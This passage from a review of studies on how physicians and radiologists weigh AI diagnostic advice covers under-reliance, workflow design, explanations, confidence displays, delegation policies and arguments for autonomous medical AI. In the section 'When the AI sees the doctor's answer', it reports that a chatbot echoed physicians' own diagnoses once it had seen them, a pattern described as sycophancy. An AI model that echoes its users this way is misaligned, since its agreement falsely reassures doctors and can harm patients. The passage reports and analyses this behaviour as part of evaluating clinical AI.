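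Experiments with mock jurors can separate the two pressures if all the jurors read about the same missed cancer and the same harm. Some would read that an AI flagged the cancer and the doctor overruled it, some that the AI missed it too, and some that the doctor worked without AI. If jurors blame the doctor who overruled the AI more than the doctor who worked without it, the threat of a lawsuit encourages doctors to accept warnings. If they blame the doctor less when the AI also missed the cancer, the threat encourages doctors to accept all-clears as well. Both results would make liability a poor explanation for neglect. Liability would be a better explanation if jurors were hardest on doctors who had followed the AI.

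The experimenter would also need a case about a false alarm, such as an unnecessary operation. A doctor who fears being sued for missing a disease has a reason to ignore an AI's all-clear but not its warnings, so a single measure of her willingness to follow AI could hide the effect.

The participants in the radiology experiment knew that the cases were old, so nobody could sue them over a mistake, yet they still gave the AI too little weight. They may have brought habits from the clinic. But liability seems most likely to make doctors reluctant to lower their estimate of disease, and the participants' behaviour did not fit that pattern. Agarwal and colleagues leave the legal consequences of using AI to future work.

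### What the doctor knows and the AI doesn't

The best argument for discounting accurate AI is that clinicians have contextual information. That information can justify overruling the AI in two ways, but neither justifies giving the AI little weight in every case.

Sometimes the information changes how likely the disease was to begin with. Suppose an AI flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine, and a patient's history puts the odds before the flag at 1 to 36. After the flag, the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The doctor may reasonably decide against treatment, overruling the AI even though she has given its evidence full weight.

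At other times the information shows that something other than the illness triggered the flag. Suppose the AI flags 900 of 1,000 ill patients and 100 of 1,000 healthy ones. In each group, 50 patients have an old scar that always triggers a flag, and the doctor knows from their histories which patients have one. For patients with scars, a flag is no evidence of illness, because the AI flags them whether they are ill or not, so she should ignore it. For the others, the AI flags 850 of 950 ill patients and 50 of 950 healthy ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 17.

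So a doctor who knows which patients to ignore the AI for also has reason to trust it more for the rest. If she instead responds to its occasional errors by treating every flag as having a likelihood ratio of 3, she will trust it too much when there is a scar and far too little when there isn't.

The radiology experiment partly tests whether participants discounted the AI because they had information it lacked. If so, they should have moved less toward the AI when they had the patient's history, but Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference. The test is weak, because the history improved accuracy by only 4% and a well-informed radiologist might not have needed to change her response much. Participants also saw a sharper image than the AI received, so they had some private information even without the history.

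A doctor's own judgment is most useful if she tends to be right where the AI is wrong. She may not be, since some images are difficult for everyone. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, physicians were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, even when they had not seen its answer. A doctor who correctly doubts the AI on a hard image may therefore still give a wrong answer herself.

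Researchers could distinguish justified discounting from error by looking at when doctors overrule the AI. If doctors have good reasons, they should overrule it more often when the patient's history contains relevant information that the AI lacks, and they should be right more often than the AI in those cases. A doctor who overrules the AI just as often when she has no extra information is not basing her overrides on such information.

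### Accuracy that may not travel

Unlike a patient's history, doubts about whether the AI works at a particular hospital can justify giving it less weight in every case. Suppose the developers report that it flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A hospital with older patients and different scanners might find that it still flags 90% of ill patients but also flags 30% of healthy ones, so a flag there has a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 9. A doctor there who uses 3 is weighting the flag correctly, but a researcher who relies on the published figures would think she is neglecting the AI.

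The argument supports moderate discounting better than severe discounting. A weight of 0.26 turns a likelihood ratio of 9 into about 1.8. That would be right if the AI still caught 90% of ill patients but also flagged half of the healthy ones. For a weight of 0.60 to be right, it would have to flag about a quarter of the healthy ones, which is more plausible.

In hindsight, this defence fails for the radiologists, because Agarwal and colleagues measured the AI's accuracy on the same patients the radiologists assessed, and by the panel's standard it beat most of them. But the radiologists didn't know that in advance. They knew how the AI had done in earlier research, and a careful doctor might discount such claims until she had seen the results for herself. Her discount would be reasonable given what she knew, even though it would make her assessments of patients somewhat less accurate.

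A hospital could cheaply test whether its doctors discount an accurate AI out of caution about its local performance. It would run the AI on a few hundred of its own past cases with reliable outcomes and show the doctors the results. If caution was the reason, good results should lead them to give the AI more weight, and poor results less. If good results don't change their behaviour, they had some other reason for discounting it.

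### Judged by a panel

A doctor can also appear to neglect good advice because the reference answer is wrong. The AI no longer beat most of the radiologists when the reference answers came from peers who had the patients' histories rather than from the panel. A typical radiologist may therefore have had better reason to prefer her own reading than the headline result suggests.

Agarwal and colleagues defend the panel by arguing that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses came closer to the pooled view of several experienced specialists. They add that the US Food and Drug Administration often evaluates medical AI against similar panels. They also repeated their analysis using only cases on which the panel was clearly for or against a diagnosis, and again with a lower threshold for counting a finding as present. The AI still didn't help on average. Borderline cases therefore don't explain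 the result, but both checks rely on the same five specialists, so they can't reveal a mistake that all five share.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving CT scans, which are more detailed than X-rays, to a random sample of patients, whatever the radiologist or the AI had concluded. Random selection is important because ordinary medical records omit the outcomes of most patients whose AI warnings a doctor dismissed. If the scans showed that radiologists were right in many of the cases where the panel had sided with the AI, much of the apparent neglect would have been good judgment.

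### Answering for the outcome

The doctor who signs a report is responsible for what happens to the patient, and she may have good reason to act differently from an AI built to be accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the median participant considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed disease. A doctor with those priorities should recommend a follow-up whenever the probability of disease exceeds one-third, so she is right to overrule software that labels a 40% probability of disease "negative".

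A doctor's responsibility is also a reason to look again before acting on surprising advice, particularly if the treatment is dangerous. But it shouldn't change her estimate of how likely the disease is. If the evidence supports a probability of 69%, a doctor who fears missing a disease and one who fears a needless operation should both believe 69%, even if only one of them orders the operation.

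Researchers can distinguish doctors' priorities from errors in judging probability by asking for both a probability and a decision. Suppose two doctors decline to treat a patient when the AI and the other evidence together support a probability of 69%. One says the probability is 69% but the treatment is too risky for someone so frail. The other says it is 34%. The first doctor may be right to depart from the AI, but the second has given the AI's evidence too little weight. The low weights in the radiology experiment came from stated probabilities, so different priorities alone can't explain them.

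## Can training or a better workflow close the gap?

In one recent trial, the AI received each case in full and physicians saw its assessment. The physicians scored nearly as well as the AI alone. A better workflow may therefore recover much of the benefit that doctors usually lose. But training or a new workflow can raise doctors' scores without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

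The doctor in the earlier example disagreed with the AI on 50 cases, and the AI was right in 40 of them. If a remedy made her 20 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether right or wrong, she would correct 8 more errors and make 2 new ones. If the AI had been right in only 25 of the 50 cases, she would correct 5 more errors and make 5 new ones. A remedy that helped her recognise when the AI was right would be useful in both situations.

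### A chatbot that comments on the doctor's reasoning

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 American physicians. The researchers gave the model standing instructions to analyse the case, compare its view with the physician's and comment on both, but did not retrain it. Physicians had to paste in the whole case, so they didn't need to think of the right question.

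In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before they wrote their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered alone, using resources such as Google or UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI gave its own assessment and then a table listing each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. Physicians could question the AI further before keeping or revising their answers.

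| | Mean score | Gain over conventional resources, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it. That doesn't prove that the gap has closed, because the AI's score comes from only 30 answers, five for each of six vignettes. They report that score as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract, and they give a median of 89.5% elsewhere. The AI-second group scored 5 points below the 87% figure and 8 points below the 90% figure. The graders may also have underrated the AI, because it did not rank its seven next steps and they marked the first three as if those were its best.

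The 75% for conventional resources comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI, so some of that group's gain may come from looking at the case again. The AI-first group's gain doesn't have this problem, because those physicians answered once and the researchers had assigned them to their group at random. But the AI-second physicians knew they could revise their answers, so they may have put less effort into their first attempt.

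Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and marking scheme as the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with ordinary GPT-4 scored only 76%. Everett's team credits the improvement to the customised design, but the trials differed in other ways. In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. A facilitator also showed the new participants how to paste in a case, and different graders marked the answers. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to give some physicians the same demonstration but an ordinary chatbot.

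The improvement may also have little to do with how much weight physicians gave the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the 2024 trial did not test whether poor prompting caused its result. If poor prompting was the cause, a system that always provides a full analysis would raise scores even if physicians discounted its advice as heavily as before.

Physicians changed important decisions after seeing the AI's assessment, mostly for the better, so their gains did not come only from writing fuller answers. Everett and colleagues scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the AI-second group, this score rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's assessment and fell in 8%. The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13.

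This doesn't show that the physicians were good at recognising correct advice. An AI that scores almost 90% can improve far more answers than it can spoil, so physicians who accepted its suggestions without checking them would also have done better. At least one participant did check the AI's claims, pointing out that a patient it had described as feverish had a temperature of only 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold for a fever.

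### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

The AI was supposed to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but in the AI-second group it received the case and the answers together. Everett and colleagues noticed that its analysis often resembled the physician's. They took a random sample of 58 encounters, half from each group, and checked how often the AI's list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. It did so in 48% of encounters when the AI had seen those diagnoses, and in 3% when it had not. The figures for next steps were 52% and 24%.

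The researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample covered just two vignettes. Still, the difference in diagnoses is large and is consistent with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

This tendency makes the AI's agreement less informative. Suppose an independent AI lists a physician's diagnosis 80% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong. Its agreement should then multiply her odds of being right by four. If showing the AI her answer raises those figures to 95% and 70%, its agreement should multiply her odds by only about 1.4. A physician who still treats it as an independent second opinion will become too confident. This is signal dependence neglect, but here the workflow creates much of the overlap. A hospital could avoid that overlap by having the AI analyse the case in a separate conversation before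 it receives the physician's answer.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI's independence may explain some of this advantage. Physicians may also accept advice more readily before they commit to an answer, although the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

### Answering before seeing the AI

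Radiologists already use both orders. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved products work as a second reader, meaning the radiologist reads the images alone, then again with the AI's results. This should protect her independent judgment, but it may also make her reluctant to change her mind.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while eight had to record their own answers first. After seeing the AI's results, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and they revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

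Showing the AI's results from the start made the radiologists somewhat more likely to agree with it. They reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% among those who answered before seeing them. But they accepted more wrong advice as well as more right advice. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were 96% accurate when the AI was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who answered first. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% and 90%, and below the AI's 94%. The experiment had too few participants to reliably detect small differences.

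The physicians in Everett's trial were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. Fourteen of the 43 in the AI-second group did not chat with the AI beyond the required steps, but all of them changed something after reading its assessment. Differences between the tasks might explain this. The veterinary radiologists received only a flag and a confidence score for each of 33 findings, which gave them little reason to reconsider a decision they had just made. The physicians received an argument about a single case, including objections to their own diagnoses.

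Answering first doesn't have to take much longer. In both experiments, the difference in time between the two orders was small enough to be due to chance.

### Teaching doctors to use a chatbot

Doctors trained to enter the whole case will get better advice from an LLM, and those trained to recognise where LLMs tend to fail may judge that advice better. Three randomised trials in Pakistan recruited physicians who had already received training in AI, but none establishes how much the training helped.

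In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians worked through up to six vignettes. Those with access to an LLM averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. After adjustment, the gain was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), several times larger than in the American trials. All participants had completed 20 hours of training, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), whose researchers led the trial. The researchers randomised access to the LLM, not the training, so untrained physicians might have gained just as much.

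The large gain may instead reflect a low starting point. Physicians with conventional resources averaged about 75% in Everett's trial, which left much less room for improvement. The trained physicians who could use the LLM also still scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM alone (confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5).

The physicians were probably right to depart from the AI in some cases. LUMS reports that they outperformed it in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the research, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. If so, physicians trained simply to defer to the AI would have done worse in these cases.

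In the second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors substantially lowered the scores of physicians who had completed a similar course. The course may still have made them less vulnerable to such errors. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

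### Reasons and sources

An explanation gives a doctor something to check, so it could in principle make her more likely to accept correct advice without making her more likely to accept wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases. Some radiologists worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

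Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could easily be due to chance. The table shows how often radiologists' final diagnoses matched GPT-4's first choice, with ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with sound explanations separately from those with flawed ones.

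| What GPT-4 provided | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Compared with the diagnosis alone, the step-by-step reasoning seems to have made radiologists more likely to accept right advice, without much effect on whether they accepted wrong advice. The list did the opposite, perhaps because radiologists who see five possibilities stop looking for a sixth. Doctors often make such lists themselves, so a familiar format may still mislead them.

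Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a bare diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, so the groups received advice of different quality and saw mistakes on different cases. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. Radiologists in that group also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was flawed (94%) than when it was sound (91%), which we would not expect if they were checking the reasoning closely.

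Another experiment found no benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, below the 76% the researchers had told them to expect from the AI. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, and its effect did not clearly depend on whether the AI was right.

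A doctor can also check an AI's answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

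The physicians still left many of CORA's corrections unused. In 171 cases, a physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician adopted CORA's answer in 110 of them, so under-reliance left 61 errors uncorrected. Over-reliance created 17 errors among the 48 cases in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Before revising their answers, the physicians also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and their reactions depended heavily on that judgment.

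| Did any source seem to support CORA's answer? | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's advice, right or wrong, when a source appeared to support it. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. It was therefore sensible to trust supported answers more, but physicians who did so risked accepting a wrong answer that a source seemed to support.

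The comparison doesn't show that citations caused the difference, because every physician saw them. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told participants to rate the sources without regard to whether the answer was correct, but people may find that hard to do. To measure the effect of citations, researchers would have to show some physicians the same answers without them.

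### Showing the AI's confidence

If doctors knew when an AI was likely to be wrong, they could save their scepticism for those cases. The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone. It recommended interfaces that show uncertainty and help users verify answers.

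Confidence figures alone are unlikely to correct neglect. The 227 radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw a probability for every finding and still gave the AI too little weight. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, participants agreed with the AI less and took longer when it showed low confidence, but their performance did not change significantly. High confidence did not significantly increase agreement. A display with these effects might reduce over-reliance, but it would do little for a doctor who already discounts good advice.

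Gor and colleagues likewise found that the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether the trivia teams would switch to its answer. They also cite a more encouraging 2020 medical study by Tschandl and others, in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with an AI that showed its confidence than with one that did not.

The way software displays a confidence score can affect experts' decisions more than the score itself. The veterinary radiologists saw a score for every finding, plus a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. Those who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. The evidence was nearly the same in both groups of findings, so the triangle probably caused much of the difference. Designers could use such a signal to counteract neglect, but it would also lead experts to accept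 more of the AI's errors.

A better signal would depend on an outside check of each answer. In the third trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers based these ratings on the average from three LLMs of different families.

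The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Whether the same signals would help in a clinic depends on how they affected responses to correct advice, which the overall score does not show. If they had no effect on the vignettes with correct advice, the gain on the three with flawed advice must have been about 15 points. Physicians who reacted the same way to an AI that is wrong in one case in ten would gain about 1.5 points on average. But if the signals also made physicians doubt correct advice, lowering their scores on those vignettes by 5 points, the gain on the flawed ones must have been about 20 points. With the more accurate AI, physicians would then lose about 2.5 points on average. A remedy for over-reliance can therefore succeed in a trial with many planted errors but make neglect worse in practice.

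### Feedback on one's own accuracy

Doctors may also need to know how often they themselves are wrong, though the evidence that this would help is indirect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence in a participant's first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation. This is reasonable if confident people are usually right, but otherwise they may reject correct advice. Martin found that, among equally accurate radiologists, those with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more from AI, although that result was fragile.

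The clinicians in Nairobi received feedback only on how often they left warnings unaddressed, which could encourage them to act on any warning, including a mistaken one.

Feedback on accuracy would be more useful if it covered the cases in which the doctor and the AI disagreed. A radiologist who believes she is right in half of these disagreements, and learns that she is right in only a fifth, has good reason to follow the AI more. A single overall figure would not tell her which of the AI's answers to accept, so she might accept more of them all. Separate figures for each finding would guide her better. In the radiology experiment, many participants had reason to trust the AI on a partly collapsed lung and rely more on themselves for fluid.

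## Should some cases be decided by AI alone?

Training and better displays still leave a doctor in charge of every case. A hospital could instead let AI decide some cases alone, give others to an unassisted doctor, and save AI assistance for the cases where it helps. Agarwal and colleagues used data from their radiology experiment to work out how best to divide the cases. They concluded that most should go to either the AI or an unassisted radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI.

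### Choosing who decides

The AI can produce a prediction for every image at almost no cost, so a hospital can use that prediction to assign the case. For each option, it adds the cost of the expected errors to the cost of the doctor's time, then picks the cheapest:

total cost = m × expected errors + cost of time

Here m is the dollar cost of missing a disease. The unit of error is one missed disease, so a false alarm that is half as bad as a miss counts as 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, with or without AI, because assistance made little difference to reading time. They set this cost at zero when the AI decides alone.

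The table shows a made-up example in which a missed disease costs $1,000. Each cell gives the expected errors per 100 patients, followed by the total cost per patient.

| AI's prediction | AI alone | Unassisted radiologist | Assisted radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 1 ($10) | 3 ($40) | 2 ($30) |
| Around 50% | 30 ($300) | 22 ($230) | 25 ($260) |

When the prediction is close to 0%, AI help makes the radiologist more accurate, but the AI alone is better still and takes none of her time. When it is around 50%, she does best without the AI. If a missed disease cost only $100, the AI should decide these uncertain cases too, because the cost per patient would be $30, compared with $32 for the unassisted radiologist. She would still make fewer errors than the AI, but the difference would not justify $10 of her time.

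A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would never need to work without the AI, since its prediction could only help her and would take no extra time. The hospital would then choose only between using the AI alone and having the radiologist work with it.

### Fewer errors in less time

Agarwal and colleagues report their main delegation results for airspace opacity, one of the two broad findings in the experiment. Unassisted radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient, and their errors were as harmful as about 12.4 missed diseases per 100 patients. The policy with the fewest errors reduced this harm and saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. That saving matches the 49% of cases it gave to the AI alone, at $10 of radiologist time per case.

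If a missed disease costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51%, and read most of these without AI. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence perfectly, and a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone and radiologists would read the other 79% with its help. Training that corrected the mistakes radiologists make when they combine the evidence would therefore remove most of the reason to keep them and AI apart.

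These results come directly from the radiologists' recorded decisions, not from the disputed estimates of how much weight radiologists gave the AI. However, they depend on the expert panel's judgments. If the radiologists' peers were closer to the truth than the panel was, the AI should decide fewer cases.

The savings may also be smaller in practice, because the policy deals with one finding at a time. If the AI can safely rule out airspace opacity but is unsure about the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image. Agarwal and colleagues say their approach best suits patients whose doctor is looking for one problem. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the AI had already taken the easy cases. The researchers did not try the policy on new cases, so they could not observe this.

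### A policy tested on new cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) ran such a test, though with members of the public checking facts. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. The researchers compared people's accuracy at each probability with the AI's. When the AI gave 50%, it was no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people would have done better to copy it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and leave the rest to people. In the second stage, the researchers tested this policy and several others on 2,000 new participants.

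| Policy | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Unassisted people decide everything | 68.9% |
| Assisted people decide everything | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, unassisted people decide the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, assisted people decide the rest | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one. Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A statistical formula that combined each person's answer with the AI's probability reached only 75.3%, so a better way of combining the two would have gained little.

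The participants underused the AI for a different reason from the radiologists. In the log-odds formula, they gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6, so their main mistake was to trust themselves too much. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their response to the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the two experiments also differed in the task and the type of AI. Designing a delegation policy doesn't require knowing why people make errors, because the policy depends only on how accurate they are.

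The researchers also estimated how the best policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. With web access, Sol judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. People would still decide 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 in the same calculation for GPT-4o. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Nobody has tested these estimates on people working with Sol. The researchers assumed that people would respond to a probability of 80% from Sol, for example, just as participants responded to 80% from GPT-4o.

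The method may not carry over easily to X-rays, because it assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that this assumption typically fails when a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, as a radiologist and an image classifier do.

### When better AI makes the doctor redundant

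In Amin and colleagues' model, a person and an AI each have a set of equally informative clues, and some clues are in both sets. If the person ignores this overlap and treats the AI's answer as independent, they count the shared clues twice.

Suppose a doctor has 10 clues. The table applies the model to three AIs, leaving out any information she had before examining the patient. It shows the expected squared error, scaled so that the doctor alone scores 100 and lower is better.

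| | AI with 5 clues, 4 shared | AI with 5 clues, 1 shared | AI with 40 clues, 8 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 200 | 25 |
| Assisted doctor who ignores the overlap | 102 | 76 | 26 |
| The same doctor, giving the AI a quarter of the weight | 97 | 85 | 41 |
| Assisted doctor who combines the clues correctly | 91 | 71 | 24 |

The first AI adds one new clue, but the doctor who ignores the overlap does slightly worse with its help because she double-counts four clues she already had. The second AI is no more accurate than the first, but it helps her a lot because most of its clues are new to her. The third AI is so accurate that she should leave the decision to it unless she can learn to allow for the overlap.

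Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, AI alone will eventually outperform people assisted by it. When the doctor already has a large share of the AI's clues, assistance may never be the best option. They assume that an AI improves by collecting more clues from the same pool, so that share stays about the same. A new kind of scan, or access to patients' histories, could change it.

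In the third row, the doctor gives each AI a quarter of the proper weight, which avoids the harm from the first, weak AI but loses much of the benefit of the third, strong one. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off using data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about 28% of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone still did better than the people it assisted. Kong and colleagues estimate that the right level of trust would have raised accuracy by another 2.6 points for people using GPT-4o, and by almost nothing for people using Llama.

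In these models, seeing the AI's advice never makes a perfect updater's decisions worse on average. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that it can if she then has to decide how much more information to gather. In the paper's example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Without AI, the doctor is unsure enough to order a test. The AI's advice may make her confident enough to skip it, even though the test would have improved her decision. Skipping it is still rational because it saves the cost of the test, but her patients may receive worse treatment on average.

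This cannot happen when there are only two possibilities, such as disease or no disease. Most diagnosis involves more than two, so a hospital should check whether doctors investigate less after they see an AI's answer. The fact-checkers investigated less, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most unsure.

### The argument for autonomous AI

In an essay published in JAMA on 14 August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that, in at least some parts of medicine, AI working alone could soon provide better care than physicians, including physicians who use AI. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical tasks by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

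They argue that once AI reliably outperforms physicians at a task, a physician who checks its work will tend to make the results worse. They cite the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, along with a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physicians with AI over AI alone. They blame loss of skill for this, along with algorithm aversion, which they consider strongest among experts. They also compare medicine to chess, where human-computer teams once beat computers alone but no longer did by 2017.

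Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. One of the studies the essay cites in support tested an OpenAI model. These interests are a reason to examine the essay's selection and interpretation of evidence, though they don't make its argument wrong.

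The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians (ACP) hold the opposite view. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist physicians. The ACP says AI should "complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians". Both organizations have an interest in the question, since they represent physicians, whose work AI might replace. Their view is about what role AI should have, so evidence that AI is more accurate would not be enough to refute it. But if a physician's involvement made patients worse off, the two organizations would have to justify it.

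The essay's evidence on average accuracy supports letting AI decide some cases alone, but not all of them. In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-4o alone beat the people who had its help, as the essay would predict, but the policy that gave people the uncertain statements beat both. An AI can be better than doctors overall but worse on cases that a hospital could identify in advance. The estimates for Sol suggest that the advantage of giving people the uncertain cases may shrink as AI improves.

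Chess is also a poor guide to how soon that will happen in medicine, because both players can see the whole board, whereas a doctor may know something about the patient that isn't in the record. Assisted doctors also don't necessarily do worse than AI alone. Physicians using the customised version of GPT-4 described earlier scored almost as well as the AI.

### From simulated cases to patients

Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations, as its authors acknowledge. In one study, physicians rated Google's AMIE system higher than other physicians for interviewing simulated patients. It received favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of 159 consultations, compared with 50% for the physicians. In another study, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, and its cost per case was 19.1% lower. But those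 physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the result doesn't show how the system compares with physicians in ordinary practice.

OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. But these were written cases, which already contained facts that someone had to collect. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria also showed that an AI can look better in a written evaluation than it does in a clinic.

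The essay's best evidence for letting AI decide alone is a 2023 randomised trial of patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin dosing is unusually suitable for automation because blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was right. The AI may also have done better partly because it could adjust the dose more often than a busy physician. Quick feedback and frequent adjustment would not help an AI much in reading a single chest X-ray.

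Data from the German breast screening programme give a rough idea of what automation might do on a large scale. If the AI's "normal" tag had been final, 1,885 women would have avoided a needless recall, but the programme would have missed 20 cancers, roughly 1% of those it found in the AI group. Letting the AI decide would be worthwhile if missing one of these cancers was less than about 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Many patients would probably consider a missed cancer worse than that, though this comparison leaves out the radiologists' time.

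### Unusual patients

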